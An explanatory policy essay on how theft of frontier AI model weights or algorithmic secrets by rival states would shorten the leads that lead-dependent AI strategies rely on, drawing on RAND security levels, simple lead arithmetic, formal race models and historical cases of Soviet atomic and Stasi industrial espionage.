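# Model weight theft and AI strategies that depend on staying ahead

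## What lead-dependent AI plans are, and what could be stolen

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Several published strategies for handling much more powerful AI start from this lead and call for a responsible company, or a group of democracies, to stay ahead and use the time well. These are lead-dependent plans, meaning that they work only if a chosen actor stays ahead for some length of time. If a rival government steals the leader's best model, or the methods behind it, that time may shrink or vanish. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading company's most advanced model, so the evidence on how much such a theft would matter is indirect.

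A lead here means how long ago the leader first reached the capability that the follower has now. If a follower's best model in December matches the leader's best model from June, the lead is six months. The lead is measured the same way whether the follower built its model, copied it or stole it.

In a democratic-lead plan, democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states. For example, *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In a lead-then-share plan, the leader later offers others the benefits of its AI, or access to it, in return for agreed conduct. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage, "even just a temporary one", and then share the benefits with countries that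 support its strategy. The two forms overlap, since Amodei's leader is also a group of democracies, but the lead has to last as long as the rivalry is dangerous in a democratic-lead plan and until the other side has accepted the offer in a lead-then-share plan.

### What a lead is for

Planners want a lead for three purposes, and theft damages each of them differently.

One use of a lead is to give the developer time for safety work. Companies that are nearly tied have a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments have a reason not to make them wait. A company with a twelve-month lead can spend three months repairing a model that misbehaves in tests and still be nine months ahead. Safety work therefore uses up the lead, and a theft of the model's weights eliminates whatever is left.

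A lead also gives its holder power to set rules. Governments and companies tend to adopt the standards that come with the best systems, and the leader's systems are the best for some years, or at least months. Part of this power survives a theft, because signed treaties and existing customers remain after a rival copies the weights. A theft would do more to weaken the leader's influence over rules still being negotiated.

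The last is leverage in a bargain. The leader can offer access to its models, or a share of the gains from them, in exchange for restraint. The offer has value only while the other side cannot get the same thing without a deal. A government that already runs a stolen copy of the leader's model may still want chips, trade or the next version, but it has much less reason to accept restraint in exchange for this one. Losing this leverage is the most direct damage that theft could do to lead-then-share plans.

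### Weights

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers show the model an enormous amount of text and other data, and use specialised chips to adjust the weights until the model predicts and answers well. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, meaning chips and time to run them, can run the model.

Producing weights is expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights are a file whose size RAND put in the terabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

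According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file also needs the model's architecture (the structure in which the weights fit together) and computing power to run the model. In 2024, that computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Companies find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the file itself. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions, and can train it further for new purposes.

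The stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind the model, but not enough to show a thief how to build the next one. The thief also needs its own chips to run the model, so a state short of compute can run fewer copies than the company it stole from. The stolen model becomes outdated as the leader keeps working. However, a thief can use it for AI research, which may make it more valuable than its age would lead one to expect.

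A terabyte is large compared with most of the traffic that leaves an office network. Sending one takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and about three months if hardware caps the outgoing flow at one megabit per second. RAND recommends physical limits like this, although its experts argued heatedly over them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

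### Algorithmic secrets

The second target is the unpublished methods, code and know-how that let a developer build a better model with the same compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its weights report, includes in this category new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply.

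Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods one year old would need about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much compute for the same result. This figure overstates what a thief could gain by stealing a developer's secret methods, because researchers published many of the advances behind the trend and anyone could use them.

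A state that steals a model's weights can use the model at once, whereas stolen methods help it build better models of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing this technique before its publication would not have given the thief a model to run, but it would have improved every language model the thief trained afterwards.

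All of this depends on the thief having compute, data and good engineers. Opinions differ on how far better methods can substitute for chips, which matters because American chip export controls are one of the main things sustaining the present lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a country with cutting-edge algorithms can offset some of its hardware disadvantage. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply compute but cannot replace it. These positions are compatible, because tripling the value of a small stock of chips helps the thief but may still leave it well behind.

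Some secrets give an advantage for weeks, until another laboratory finds the same thing, and others might give one for years. Secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most important are short enough to pass on in a conversation, which a cap on outgoing data does not prevent.

### Copying through outputs, and open release

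A rival can also learn from a model without taking anything from the developer's computers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" by training it on the teacher's outputs. The method is cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who obtained highly capable models by fine-tuning existing ones on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot directly push the frontier forward, but it can bring a follower closer to the models that the leader lets people use. It cannot be used on models that the leader keeps inside the company, which are the ones that a thief of weights would most want. Distillation campaigns by Chinese companies are already part of the dispute over how large the American lead is.

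Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). As with theft, users can then strip away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. But a developer that plans an open release can first test what the model would do if malicious users had it, and can hold back a model that fails. A thief takes a model that the developer decided not to release, possibly before its safety tests are complete, and the developer may not know about the theft. An open release also reaches everyone at once, while a state that steals a model can keep it to itself.

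Open models also limit how much a state can gain by stealing model weights. If it can already download a model five months behind the frontier, stealing the newest one moves the state forward by at most five months on the day of the theft. RAND concludes that guarding copies of a model that is already public has no benefit.

### RAND's five security levels

Most of the later discussion of weight theft uses the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report sorts 38 ways an attacker could get at weights into nine groups. Four concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing people's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are: weaknesses specific to AI systems; technical surveillance and access to isolated networks; physical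 intrusion; compromised suppliers; and the recruitment or coercion of people. Attackers have used the great majority of these methods against real targets.

The variety of attack routes matters more than their number. Heavy spending on software security does not stop a bribed employee, and guarding the stored weights does not help if a researcher has left a second copy somewhere else. RAND therefore defined its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack operation that the whole system should withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

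| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders (employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
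| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus decades of accumulated access |

RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, it judged that no company could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary hardware did not exist, and RAND thought the work might take about five years and need help from national security agencies. Much of the difficulty is commercial, because a company that funds its lead by selling access to a model has to keep that model connected to the internet. RAND did not think that standard products and practices could defend a connected system against a determined and capable state.

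These are expert judgements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they agreed least about state attackers, the cases that matter most here. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Public evidence cannot easily settle this, because most such operations never become public. For the same reason, RAND thought its estimates might be too low.

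For a lead-dependent plan, the important distinction is between SL4 and SL5. The leading cyber powers can mount an SL4-class operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets. Whether a frontier model is one of those targets depends on how much a state wants it. Lead-dependent plans are based on the premise that the most advanced AI will shift the balance of power between nations, and a rival government that believes this has strong reason to target the weights. It is therefore hard to argue both that the lead is decisive and that SL4 is enough to protect it.

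The 2024 levels apply to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, with 44 routes in the same nine groups, and a company may rank higher on one scale than on the other. Deterrence is another form of protection. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked the field's needs, and they gave the highest importance score to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

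### How long protection has to last

A single theft can end a lead, so the risk grows with the time the lead must last. Suppose a state has a 3 percent chance each month (an invented figure) of obtaining the leader's newest weights. The chance that the weights stay safe is then about 69 percent over 12 months and 48 percent over 24. A plan that needs a longer lead therefore needs stronger protection, or must accept a higher risk of theft. The leader must also protect every new model from the moment training produces something worth taking, which is well before the public hears of it.

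A plan that needs N months of lead also needs at least N months of protection against theft by a state. RAND's five years, counted from 2024, end in 2029, but Anthropic wants its lead in place by 2028. Can anyone protect the weights and secrets for those N months, and if not, how much of the lead would remain after a theft?

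## How theft shortens a lead, and when it does not

How much of a lead remains after a theft depends mainly on how fast the follower works compared with the leader and how soon a thief can use a stolen model. The example below uses invented values for both to show how these factors combine, and is not a forecast.

### The arithmetic of a lead

The follower's relative research speed, r, is the number of months of the leader's progress that the follower makes by its own work in one calendar month. At r = 0.6, the follower needs ten months to repeat what the leader did in six. While both work at full speed, the lead grows by (1 − r) months every month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after lead ÷ r months, which is the longest the leader can pause without falling behind.

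If a leader is 18 months ahead and its rival progresses at 0.6 times the leader's speed (r = 0.6), the leader could pause for 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 months before the rival catches up. If the leader keeps working instead, its lead grows to 22.8 months after a year.

Suppose a rival then steals the weights of the leader's newest model and needs d months to put it to use. The leader keeps advancing during those months, so the lead falls to d, however long it was before. If d is 3, the leader can pause for only 5 months. After twelve months of full-speed work, the leader is only 7.8 months ahead, and it needs more than three years to regain a lead of 18 months. A rival that repeats the theft every six months keeps the lead between 3 and 5.4 months.

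Stolen secrets instead speed up the thief's own research, which raises r but leaves the current lead unchanged. If r rises from 0.6 to 0.9, an 18-month lead grows to 19.2 months after a year, rather than 22.8. The longest pause the leader could take without falling behind drops immediately from 30 months to 20, because the follower would close the same gap faster.

| Case | Lead at the start (months) | Longest affordable pause (months) | Lead after 12 months at full speed |
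|---|---|---|---|
| No theft (r = 0.6) | 18 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Weights stolen (d = 3, r = 0.6) | 3 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Secrets stolen (r = 0.9) | 18 | 20 | 19.2 |
| Both stolen (d = 3, r = 0.9) | 3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Stealing weights shortens the lead once, while stealing secrets speeds up the thief's later progress. In this example, the stolen weights remove 15 months of lead immediately. The stolen secrets remove 0.3 months every month, so they would take more than four years to do the same damage. If they pushed r above 1, however, the lead would shrink even while the leader worked as fast as it could.

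Theft does little to shorten a lead that is already short. If the lead is six months and the thief needs three months to get the stolen model running (d = 3), theft cuts the lead by three months. If the stolen copy is already four months old, it will be seven months behind by the time it is running, and the thief gains nothing because its own model is only six months behind. A plan that depends on a long lead therefore has more to lose from theft than one that depends on a short lead.

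### Why steal weights, and how they age

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could not make much money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Another state might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but that price is hard to justify if free models are only a couple of months behind. A thief could also use a model stripped of its safeguards for surveillance or weapons work. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research.

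A thief cannot learn how to build the next model from the weights alone, although Banerjee notes a possible exception if the developer trained the model on internal documents and the thief can get it to repeat them. But the arithmetic was based on the assumption that the thief carries on from the stolen model as if it had built the model itself.

At the opposite extreme, the thief can run the model but learns nothing from it. Its own research is still 18 months behind, and the stolen model falls another month behind for every month the leader works at full speed. After a year the lead is therefore 15 months, rather than 7.8. After 25 months the thief's own models have caught up with the stolen one, and the theft no longer affects the lead. If the leader pauses, the thief stays three months behind for a long time, but it cannot overtake until its own research has made up the full 18 months,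 which takes 30 months, as before.

Real cases would probably fall in between. A thief can learn something by training new models on the stolen model's outputs. Banerjee also points out that an attacker who reaches the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too, which would put the result closer to the last row of the table.

### When the follower's speed comes from the leader

The example treats r as constant, but part of a follower's progress may come from watching and copying the leader. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes knowledge about AI as leaky, so that a leader's acceleration often speeds up its competitors. *America First* (2026), a commentary on American AI policy, raises the possibility that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown might slow both countries without a treaty.

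Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put this into a formal model. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = a + δ × gap

Here a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining capability gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap narrows, so copying contributes less each month and the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. If a is constant and the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up in (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

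Gan started from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a halted leader. If a follower stays six months behind a moving leader but would need 12 months to catch a halted one, it must be getting most of its progress from copying. Gan's full calibration puts the share of progress from copying at 81 percent. This figure is inferred from the group's judgements, not measured, and is sensitive to them. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a lead of four months implies 94 percent and a lead of eight months implies 58 percent.

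The formula lead ÷ r can therefore give a pause that is too short or too long. It gives six months if all of this follower's progress is counted as its own work (r = 1), and about 30 months if only the fifth that really is its own work is counted. The assumed 12 months lies between these figures. Anyone who estimates r from a follower's past speed will underestimate how long a leader can pause if much of that speed came from copying.

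Protecting secrets looks valuable in this model. When Gan halved the rate of copying to represent better security around algorithms, the catch-up time rose from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, to represent chip controls, raised it to 13.3 months. Gan did not model the cost or feasibility of either measure.

A single theft of weights by a follower like Gan's would also do less lasting damage to the lead. This follower does its own research at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. After the theft brought it nearly level, it would soon fall back until copying picked up again or it stole another model.

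### Stealing a model that does research

Theft looks worse for the leader if the stolen model can speed up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that multiplies its developer's research speed by five. If only the leader has such a model, the follower's relative speed drops from 0.6 to 0.12, and an 18-month lead grows to more than 28 months within a year. If the follower steals the model and uses it equally well, its relative speed returns to 0.6. The theft also cuts the lead to three months, so a year later the lead is only 7.8 months.

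A thief with few chips could not use the model as well as the leader, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project estimated that a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, each as productive as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25 times, because the researchers would be waiting for compute. A stolen research model would therefore raise r by much less in a country with a fraction of the leader's chips.

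### The compute reply

The strongest objection to this argument is that the real lead is in chips, and a thief cannot copy a data centre. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the group's AI 2027 scenario, makes this case in detail. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and it expects these shares to hold through 2027. In the scenario, China steals both weights and secrets but never fully closes the gap.

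Anthropic adds that an advantage in compute reinforces itself, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, and its models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, the American chip designer, in 2026. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argued that the developers with the most compute can run the most automated workers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent.

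In the arithmetic, r depends mostly on chips, and a theft of weights does not change it. If extra compute lets the leader move five times as fast as the follower (r = 0.2), the leader would rebuild its lead from 3 months to 12.6 within a year. It could also still run far more copies of the model than the thief. The reply is therefore convincing for a leader that keeps working at full speed and gets its advantage from running AI on a very large scale.

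The compute argument is much less convincing for a leader that wants to pause. If theft cuts an 18-month lead to three months, the longest possible pause at r = 0.2 falls from 90 months to 15. Compute still helps, since the pause after theft would be only 5 months at r = 0.6, but theft removes five-sixths of the time in both cases. Plans that use the lead for safety work depend on that time.

Some dangerous uses of a stolen model also require running only a few copies. Anthropic, which built Claude Mythos Preview, warns that if a Chinese company had built a similar model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks. A government that stole such a model would not be first, but it could start searching for flaws with far fewer chips than a company needs to serve millions of customers.

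National compute totals can also mislead, because what matters is how much compute one project can use. According to the AI Futures Project, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, while DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1 percent. If China gathered most of its chips into one national project, that project would have about 10 percent, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American project. The American advantage would be at most two to one, not five to one. A thief that also had the leader's algorithms could make up part of the remaining gap.

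A plan that relies on a compute advantage to survive theft also relies on export controls, because they affect how long that advantage lasts. The AI Futures Project expects that China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. It describes strict enforcement as the difference between a slight American lead in 2027 that nearly vanishes by 2030 and a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond.

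### A theft that nobody notices

A leader can only plan around the lead it thinks it has. Suppose it believes it is 18 months ahead and begins a 12-month pause for safety work, but a rival has secretly stolen its newest weights and is only three months behind. If the rival advances at 0.6 times the leader's normal pace (r = 0.6), it draws level after five months. When the pause ends, the leader is 4.2 months behind and may still believe it is ahead.

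Gan's model includes a similar problem, in which a follower secretly breaks an agreed pause. The leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the breach and restart work in less time than the follower needs to catch up. Because both sides keep adding chips during the pause, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Detection within ten months is therefore soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

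Developers have some ways to recognise a stolen model. Banerjee suggests training the model to give an unusual response to a secret passphrase. This works if the thief sells access or publishes the weights, but not if a government keeps the model for its own staff.

Leaders can also overestimate how close a rival is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that a rival is months from a breakthrough can destabilise relations between states, because governments act on rumours. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a Cold War example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in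 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A false belief that a rival has stolen a model could similarly persuade a leader to give up a pause that its lead was long enough to allow.

### Formal models of risky races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowledge of a rival's progress affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter called enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

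In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", a race between two teams with full enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2 becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about those capabilities. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a theft cut its margin to 0.1 and both sides knew it, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.1. The theft would make a disaster more likely even if the thief never won the race.

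The comparison can reverse when the rivals are less hostile. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but real companies usually have some idea of how capable they are.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed instead that a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning, and they used a parameter, m, to measure how decisive a small advantage is. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is high. In the case they plot, the switch comes at m = 6, where a state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that, public information makes the race safer, because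 states that discover they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues liken public information to a world in which espionage makes secrets impossible to keep, so leaky laboratories are most dangerous when small leads decide the outcome.

Both models concern knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied knowledge of whether a rival has stopped. In their model, two firms profit from better technology, but every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each learns about the other's decision very slowly, both may race forever because each expects the other to keep going, and disaster is then certain. If they learn fast enough, they always stop eventually. Faster detection can still backfire when the firms only partly trust each other,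 because each may wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

These are models of ideal players, and there is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is one behavioural test, and its title gives the main result. If the same holds for governments, a state that is far behind might take more risks than one that has caught up, even if it caught up by theft.

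### Could penetrable laboratories steady a rivalry?

Some of this work suggests that it might be safer if no country could keep its AI projects secret. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Rivals may keep pace with the project if they can spy on it, but if they can't, they may attack it out of fear of what it will produce.

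Simulation games have produced both theft and military conflict. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across the games. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. A state that can get back into the race through theft may have less reason to start a war.

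Theft could also make winning less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause on superintelligence is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks, or the threat of them, can stop a leader from rushing ahead and make a large advantage harder to reach, although this depends on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier model by Stafford and others found that a larger gap between rivals raises the risk when they are very hostile and lowers it when they are not. If so, closing the gap by theft would lower the risk only in the most hostile rivalries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives another reason to worry about theft in milder rivalries, because in its model a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with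 the leader.

This view's main weakness is that it treats seeing into a laboratory and stealing its weights as the same thing. Seeing that a rival has stopped work gives a state a reason to stop too, but stealing the rival's best model closes the gap between them, and a small gap makes agreements harder to keep. In Gan's model, if two paused countries are equally capable, either can take the lead as soon as it secretly restarts, before the other has time to respond.

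Theft would also weaken bargains like the one modelled in *The IAEA Solution*, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Governments could get most of the calming effect by agreeing to openness. According to Lawfare, the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes great transparency between the United States and China about AI research to prevent a race. During the pause the plan calls for, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Each side could then check what the other was doing without having a copy of its weights.

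## What past state espionage gained for the thieves

Governments have long stolen technology from one another, but it is usually hard to tell how much the thief gained. Two cases left enough evidence to estimate the gain. Soviet spies took American atomic secrets in the 1940s, and East Germany spied on Western industry through the 1970s and 1980s. Both countries gained a good deal, though neither caught up through theft alone.

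### The Soviet atomic bomb

Writers on AI governance often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history. The most detailed treatment of spying is Guive Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which covers the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

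The two most important spies were physicists. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944. Ted Hall was 19 when he offered to help the Soviet Union. They and other spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of enriching uranium and plans of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Soviet intelligence also received the design of the plutonium bomb twice, from different people.

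That design was the most valuable item. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, but this does not work with plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs explosives around its core to squeeze it evenly, which is much harder to design. Fuchs also reported how often plutonium atoms split on their own, which bomb designers need to know. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says the figure was completely new to Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to test.

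The Soviet Union tested a bomb built to the American design on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Most accounts put the time saved by spying at one or two years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs* gives that range for Fuchs's information. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, told its writer that spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years.

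Holloway's own figure is somewhat higher. In his 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb*, he wrote that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so the intelligence would have saved between 16 months and a little over three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty.

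These figures are informed guesses about what would have happened without the spying. Assadi thinks Holloway's figure is probably a subjective judgement but finds it believable, since checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. If spying did save one to three years, it cut the American lead from between five and seven years to four, a reduction of 20 to 43 percent.

### Why the Soviet bomb still took four years

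A shortage of uranium held up the Soviet programme even after its scientists had the design. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where its uranium would come from. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The find may therefore have saved about as much time on the reactor as many historians think espionage saved on the whole bomb.

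The Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in its zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 its nuclear weapons programme employed more than 600,000 people. About half mined uranium or searched for it, and more than 200,000 built plants. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium.

Stolen documents also could not prevent trouble with new machinery. Problems at the first Soviet plutonium production reactor shut it down for a year, and the enrichment plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the 1949 test, which looked alarmingly early to Americans, was two years behind the Soviet schedule.

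The Soviet leadership did not always use what its spies sent. In October 1941 Moscow received a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in a few years. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

However, the stolen design weakened the American attempt to control materials. The United States and Britain had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The plutonium design let the Soviet Union use the poor ore it had, which was good enough for making plutonium. Enriching enough of that ore for a uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Assadi concludes that failing to protect information undermined the control of materials, and expects limits on chips and limits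 on information to reinforce each other in AI too. By that reasoning, restricting chip exports is less effective if a government leaves its companies' methods unguarded.

Saving a year or two can also matter a great deal if an important decision is made in that time. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the Americans. Assadi argues that without the spies the Korean War might have come later or not at all. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to judge a theft only by how many months it saves.

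### East Germany's industrial spies

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, ran informants in Western companies and universities and logged every scientific or technical item they sent. Its database survived the fall of the regime by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate statistically how the spying affected East German industry. They explained their method at length in a 2017 working paper with the same title.

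The database holds 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half the informants sent four items or fewer, while the busiest, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344. Stasi staff tagged each item with keywords, and Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 branches of industry. About two-thirds of the items they could assign to a branch concerned computers and electronics.

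They then compared these flows with total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether industries with more stolen information over three years saw the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrow over the next three. They allowed for patent applications in both countries, the initial size of the gap, and lasting differences between industries. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information narrowed the gap by about 7 percent over three years.

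This could be a coincidence of planning. The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that East Germany already expected to improve, which would make spying look more useful than it was, or into industries that were falling behind, which would make it look less useful. Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways:

- They looked only at the flow predicted from informants already active in 1970 and the industries those people then covered. The Stasi had placed these informants before the later changes in productivity.
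- They looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Someone who retires or loses a job cuts the flow of secrets for reasons that usually have nothing to do with the industry's prospects.

Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison, although the differences were not statistically significant. The second method is less reliable because nobody knows why each informant stopped informing. If West German counterintelligence had concentrated on fast-moving industries, it would exaggerate the benefit of spying. Glitz and Meyersson also repeated the analysis for 18 other developed countries, which had not received the Stasi's information. Taken together, those countries showed no significant effect, as one would expect if spying caused the East German gains.

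In the published version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their working paper's estimate was the equivalent of about 6 percent. Both versions found a benefit, but its size depends heavily on the method. According to the working paper, East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989. A 13.3 percent loss would have lowered that to about 30 percent.

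The spying was also cheap. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. The working paper's estimate of the benefit in 1988 alone was about 7.3 billion West German marks. Neither figure is precise, and the budget probably leaves out much of the cost, but the gap between them is large enough to explain why a state that is behind would keep spying.

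Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few excellent reports, so the number of stolen documents is a poor guide to the damage. The Stasi rated only 2.8 percent of the reports it graded "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. However, reports with low grades also appeared to help more than those with average grades.

### Keeping up without overtaking

East Germany's computer and electronics sector received most of the stolen information, yet West Germany's productivity lead in that sector grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. The working paper estimates that without the spying, the lead would have been 562 percent in 1989. On a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional changes, theft prevented about three-quarters of the widening.

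The spies helped most in industries where East Germany was already close behind West Germany. The estimated effect of each stolen item was about 12 times as large in the industries with the smallest gap as in those with the widest, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers near the frontier could understand the stolen material and use it. Holloway similarly argues that spies could help the Soviet bomb project because Soviet physics was already strong.

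Spying also appears to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the working paper's simulations, East German firms would have patented more without the spying, which would have offset roughly a quarter of the productivity lost by not spying. However, a firm that has copied a Western product may have little it can patent, so research may have fallen less than patent applications did.

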